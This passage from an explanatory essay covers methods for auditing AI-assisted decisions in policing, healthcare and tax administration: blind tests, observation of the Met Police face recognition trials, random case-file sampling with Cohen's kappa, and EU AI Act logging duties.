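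Finding no errors in 570 determinations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the determinations came from only 51 cases, and an examiner who misreads one bullet may misread others from the same gun. If the determinations were independent, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.5 per cent. But if we count cases instead, even if 5.7 per cent of them contained an error, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 51.

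Police could use this method to test how operators judge the software's matches, a step that laboratory studies of face recognition leave out. A quality team would submit a CCTV-style picture of a volunteer who has no photograph in the database. The software would probably return some lookalikes, and the operator should reject them all. If the operator chose one, the team would have to step in before anyone arrested that person. If operators wrongly choose someone in 5 per cent of such searches, 59 hidden tests would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake.

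Blind testing is less suitable for some workplaces. A false sepsis alert on a real ward could take a nurse away from a patient who needs help, so hospitals would do better to use simulations, even if staff recognise them. Someone also has to make the test cases convincing. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that laboratories across the country should copy Houston, but notes that many have no dedicated quality division to do this work.

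### Watching officers use face recognition

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019, in which the software alerted officers when a passer-by resembled someone on a watchlist. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six. Fussey sat in the control rooms, went to briefings and debriefings, and talked with the officers who stopped people. The police provided documents and refused no interview requests. They also saw a draft and could correct factual errors or reply, but chose to do neither. A research council, rather than the police, paid for the study.

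The researchers analysed 42 alerts from the software. Officers checked the matches, dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Even after these checks, 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person and 8 were the right one.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the police attacked the findings. The headline figure needs care because it counts every alert that nobody confirmed as an error, including 16 that officers dismissed and four for people they lost. Nobody checked the identities of those 20 people. But officers tended to stop people when in doubt, so most of the matches they dismissed were probably wrong. The number of stops is also small, so even if these six trials were typical, the true share of correct stops could be anywhere from about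 20 to 57 per cent.

Fussey and Murray also learned why so many doubtful alerts led to a stop. Control room officers sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing whether the match was credible, and every time, the street officers tried to stop the person. In one trial, street officers had handheld devices that showed them the alerts directly. They never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but often overruled a decision not to. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

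The instructions were sound. Officers heard at every briefing that a computer match was not enough to identify anyone. A reviewer who read only those instructions would have concluded that human judgement protected the public. A reviewer with a log of alerts and stops might have seen that the protection was weak, but probably not that a radio message sent too early was part of the reason.

Observation also showed that some watchlist entries were out of date. Police had assembled the lists by hand from several databases. The software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the list.

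Observers can cover only a few places and see only what happens while they are there. Finding a misuse that occurs once in a thousand cases by sitting in a control room would take far too long. But a few days of observation can help an auditor decide which questions to ask about a much larger sample of files.

### Objections to auditing individual cases

Privacy is a better argument against publishing complete logs than against showing them to an auditor. Every additional person who reads a case file intrudes on someone's privacy, but sampling keeps this intrusion small. HHS OIG, for example, requested fewer than 1 in 500 of the denials on its list. Auditors can also work on the deployer's premises under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals.

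Small police forces and hospitals may not be able to afford a careful reading of case files. One reviewer would need about four weeks to read 299 files at half an hour each, and longer if the cases required a panel. HHS OIG saved money by using doctors only for questions the coverage specialists could not settle. A regional inspectorate could spread the cost by sampling from many small organisations, although it would then learn little about each one. Random sampling is unrealistic for almost everyone when a misuse affects only 1 case in 10,000, so auditors have to rely on targeted searches and complaints instead.

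A reviewer who knows that a patient later died may see warning signs that were not obvious at the time. Auditors can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Auditors also need the information that staff saw when they decided, which can be hard to recover if staff keep updating the records, as Allegheny County's experience with recomputing old risk scores shows.

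Experts reading the same file may disagree, and simple percentages can conceal how much. Suppose two reviewers each find fault with 10 of the same 100 files, and they agree about 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 files at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

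A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the two reviewers agreed on only 5 faulty files, and each flagged 5 more that the other had passed. HHS OIG handled disagreement with written instructions, training, panels and second readings of some files. Auditors should also publish how often reviewers disagreed, because a 5 per cent error rate is weaker evidence when the reviewers dispute it.

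Staff may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Reviews of files that staff wrote before they knew about the audit largely avoid this problem, as do Houston's hidden tests. Observers can't avoid it, but the bias usually makes practice look better than it is. Officers in London stopped people on weak matches with a researcher in the room, and they were probably no more careful without him. If staff keep behaving better because they expect regular audits, the people affected benefit, but the measurements become less representative.

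In many cases nobody can be certain what the right decision was, for example whether a family needed an investigation or whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. But reviewers can often answer a narrower question. HHS OIG asked whether a request met Medicare's rules, and a police auditor can ask whether anyone checked the suspect's alibi before the arrest. Such questions cover much of what went wrong in the known wrongful arrests. They won't show whether the tool improves decisions overall, which usually takes a randomised trial.

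### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

Organisations already learn about some individual errors for free from the people affected. HHS OIG's sample allows a rough estimate of how many errors they miss if they rely on this. Its reviewers estimated that insurers had wrongly denied 1,631 prior authorisation requests that week. Within three months the insurers had reversed about 343 of those denials, mostly after an appeal by the patient or the provider. Counting only the reversed denials would therefore have found about a fifth of the errors. Both estimates have wide margins, but insurers had clearly left most of the wrongful denials in place.

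Appeal statistics can also make a system look much worse or much better than it is. Between 2014 and 2016, insurers overturned about 75 per cent of the denials that patients and providers appealed. But most people don't appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. In 2018 insurers overturned 86,193 prior authorisation denials on appeal, only about 6 per cent of the 1.5 million they had issued. Neither figure measures the error rate, which the random sample in 2019 put at 13 per cent.

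Complaints depend even more on what people know. A driver gets no notice when a former partner in the police looks up her licence plate. The Institute for Justice has collected dozens of cases in which police reportedly used plate readers to follow romantic interests, and calls its list "almost certainly an undercount". The list can include only cases that someone discovered and made public.

Incident reports come from staff, who may see errors that the people affected do not. But staff may not report an error if they think it was their fault or if they corrected it before it harmed anyone. They also need somewhere to send the report, and someone has to look for patterns. According to FedScoop, the inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted this kind of feedback loop for AI chat tools that health staff use, to help prevent harm to patients. The inspector general was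 also concerned that leaders' wish to remove barriers to innovation had led to too little risk management.

These sources are still useful because they can expose rare problems that a sample of 299 files would probably miss. Auditors can use a random sample to test whether a complaint points to a wider problem. If one patient complains that software ignored a document, auditors can check how often that happened to people who did not complain.

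### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require many organisations to keep some of the records these audits need. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and law enforcement, to record events automatically. Both deployers and providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system and put it on the market, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor how the system works, assign competent people to oversee it, and report serious incidents.

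The rules for face recognition are more specific. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The log doesn't have to include the reason for the search, but police who search for a suspect in recorded images must document the search in the case file. Defence lawyers and auditors in the United States often lack this link between a search and a case.

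Six months is a short minimum. Michigan police ran the search that wrongly identified Robert Williams about ten months before his arrest. Under a six-month rule, the state could have deleted the log before he knew he was a suspect. An organisation may keep its logs longer, and other laws may require it to, but an auditor who arrives a year after the decision may find the logs already deleted.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after sale, review it and respond to what they find. However, the original text of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), excludes the "sensitive operational data" of police forces that use a system. There are good reasons not to give a software company details of criminal investigations, but without them the company may be unable to learn how often its matches led police to the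 wrong person. An independent inspectorate with access to the files would then have to find out.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before that deadline, with effect from 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

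| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the EU postponed the duties because technical standards and the bodies that will assess systems were not ready. That is a fair reason to delay a formal assessment, but a less convincing one to delay basic logging, which companies can do without a European standard. According to the guide, the amendments also simplify documentation duties for smaller companies.

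The Act requires records and monitoring, but even when its duties apply, nobody will have to draw a random sample of decisions, read the files and publish an error rate. A regulator could use the records to audit individual cases this way if it had the staff.

### Checking documents at the US tax agency

US federal agencies must follow White House rules on managing the risks of "high-impact" AI. The inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, examined how well the IRS was following these rules in a report dated 24 September 2026. Targeted News Service lists the report as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*.

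*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that auditors interviewed programme managers and data scientists and reviewed the documentation for five uses of AI. One had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers said they had checked the quality of the data but had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. The agency accepted the recommendation to do both, and said that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using.

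The findings Bracken describes are useful, since an outsider can't assess a test that nobody wrote down. But they concern procedures and paperwork, and do not show whether the AI treated any taxpayer wrongly. A model could select the right or the wrong people for tax audits however well the IRS documented it.

Other federal reviews have also concentrated on lists and controls. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined the agriculture department's inventory of AI uses and recommended that the department keep it up to date and assess risks before allowing AI on its network. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that the IRS's inventory left out some of the agency's uses of AI. Missing records can therefore limit an audit before any case files are opened, because an auditor who chooses systems from that inventory can't choose one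 it omits.

GAO also notes that the IRS uses AI to help select tax returns for audit, a use that would suit case-file review well. Reviewers could take one random sample of returns the software selected and another of returns it passed over, then check both against the tax rules without knowing which sample each return came from. If a fault affected 1 in 100 selected returns, a sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Reviewers could then check whether the IRS employee who opened the audit had noticed the fault.
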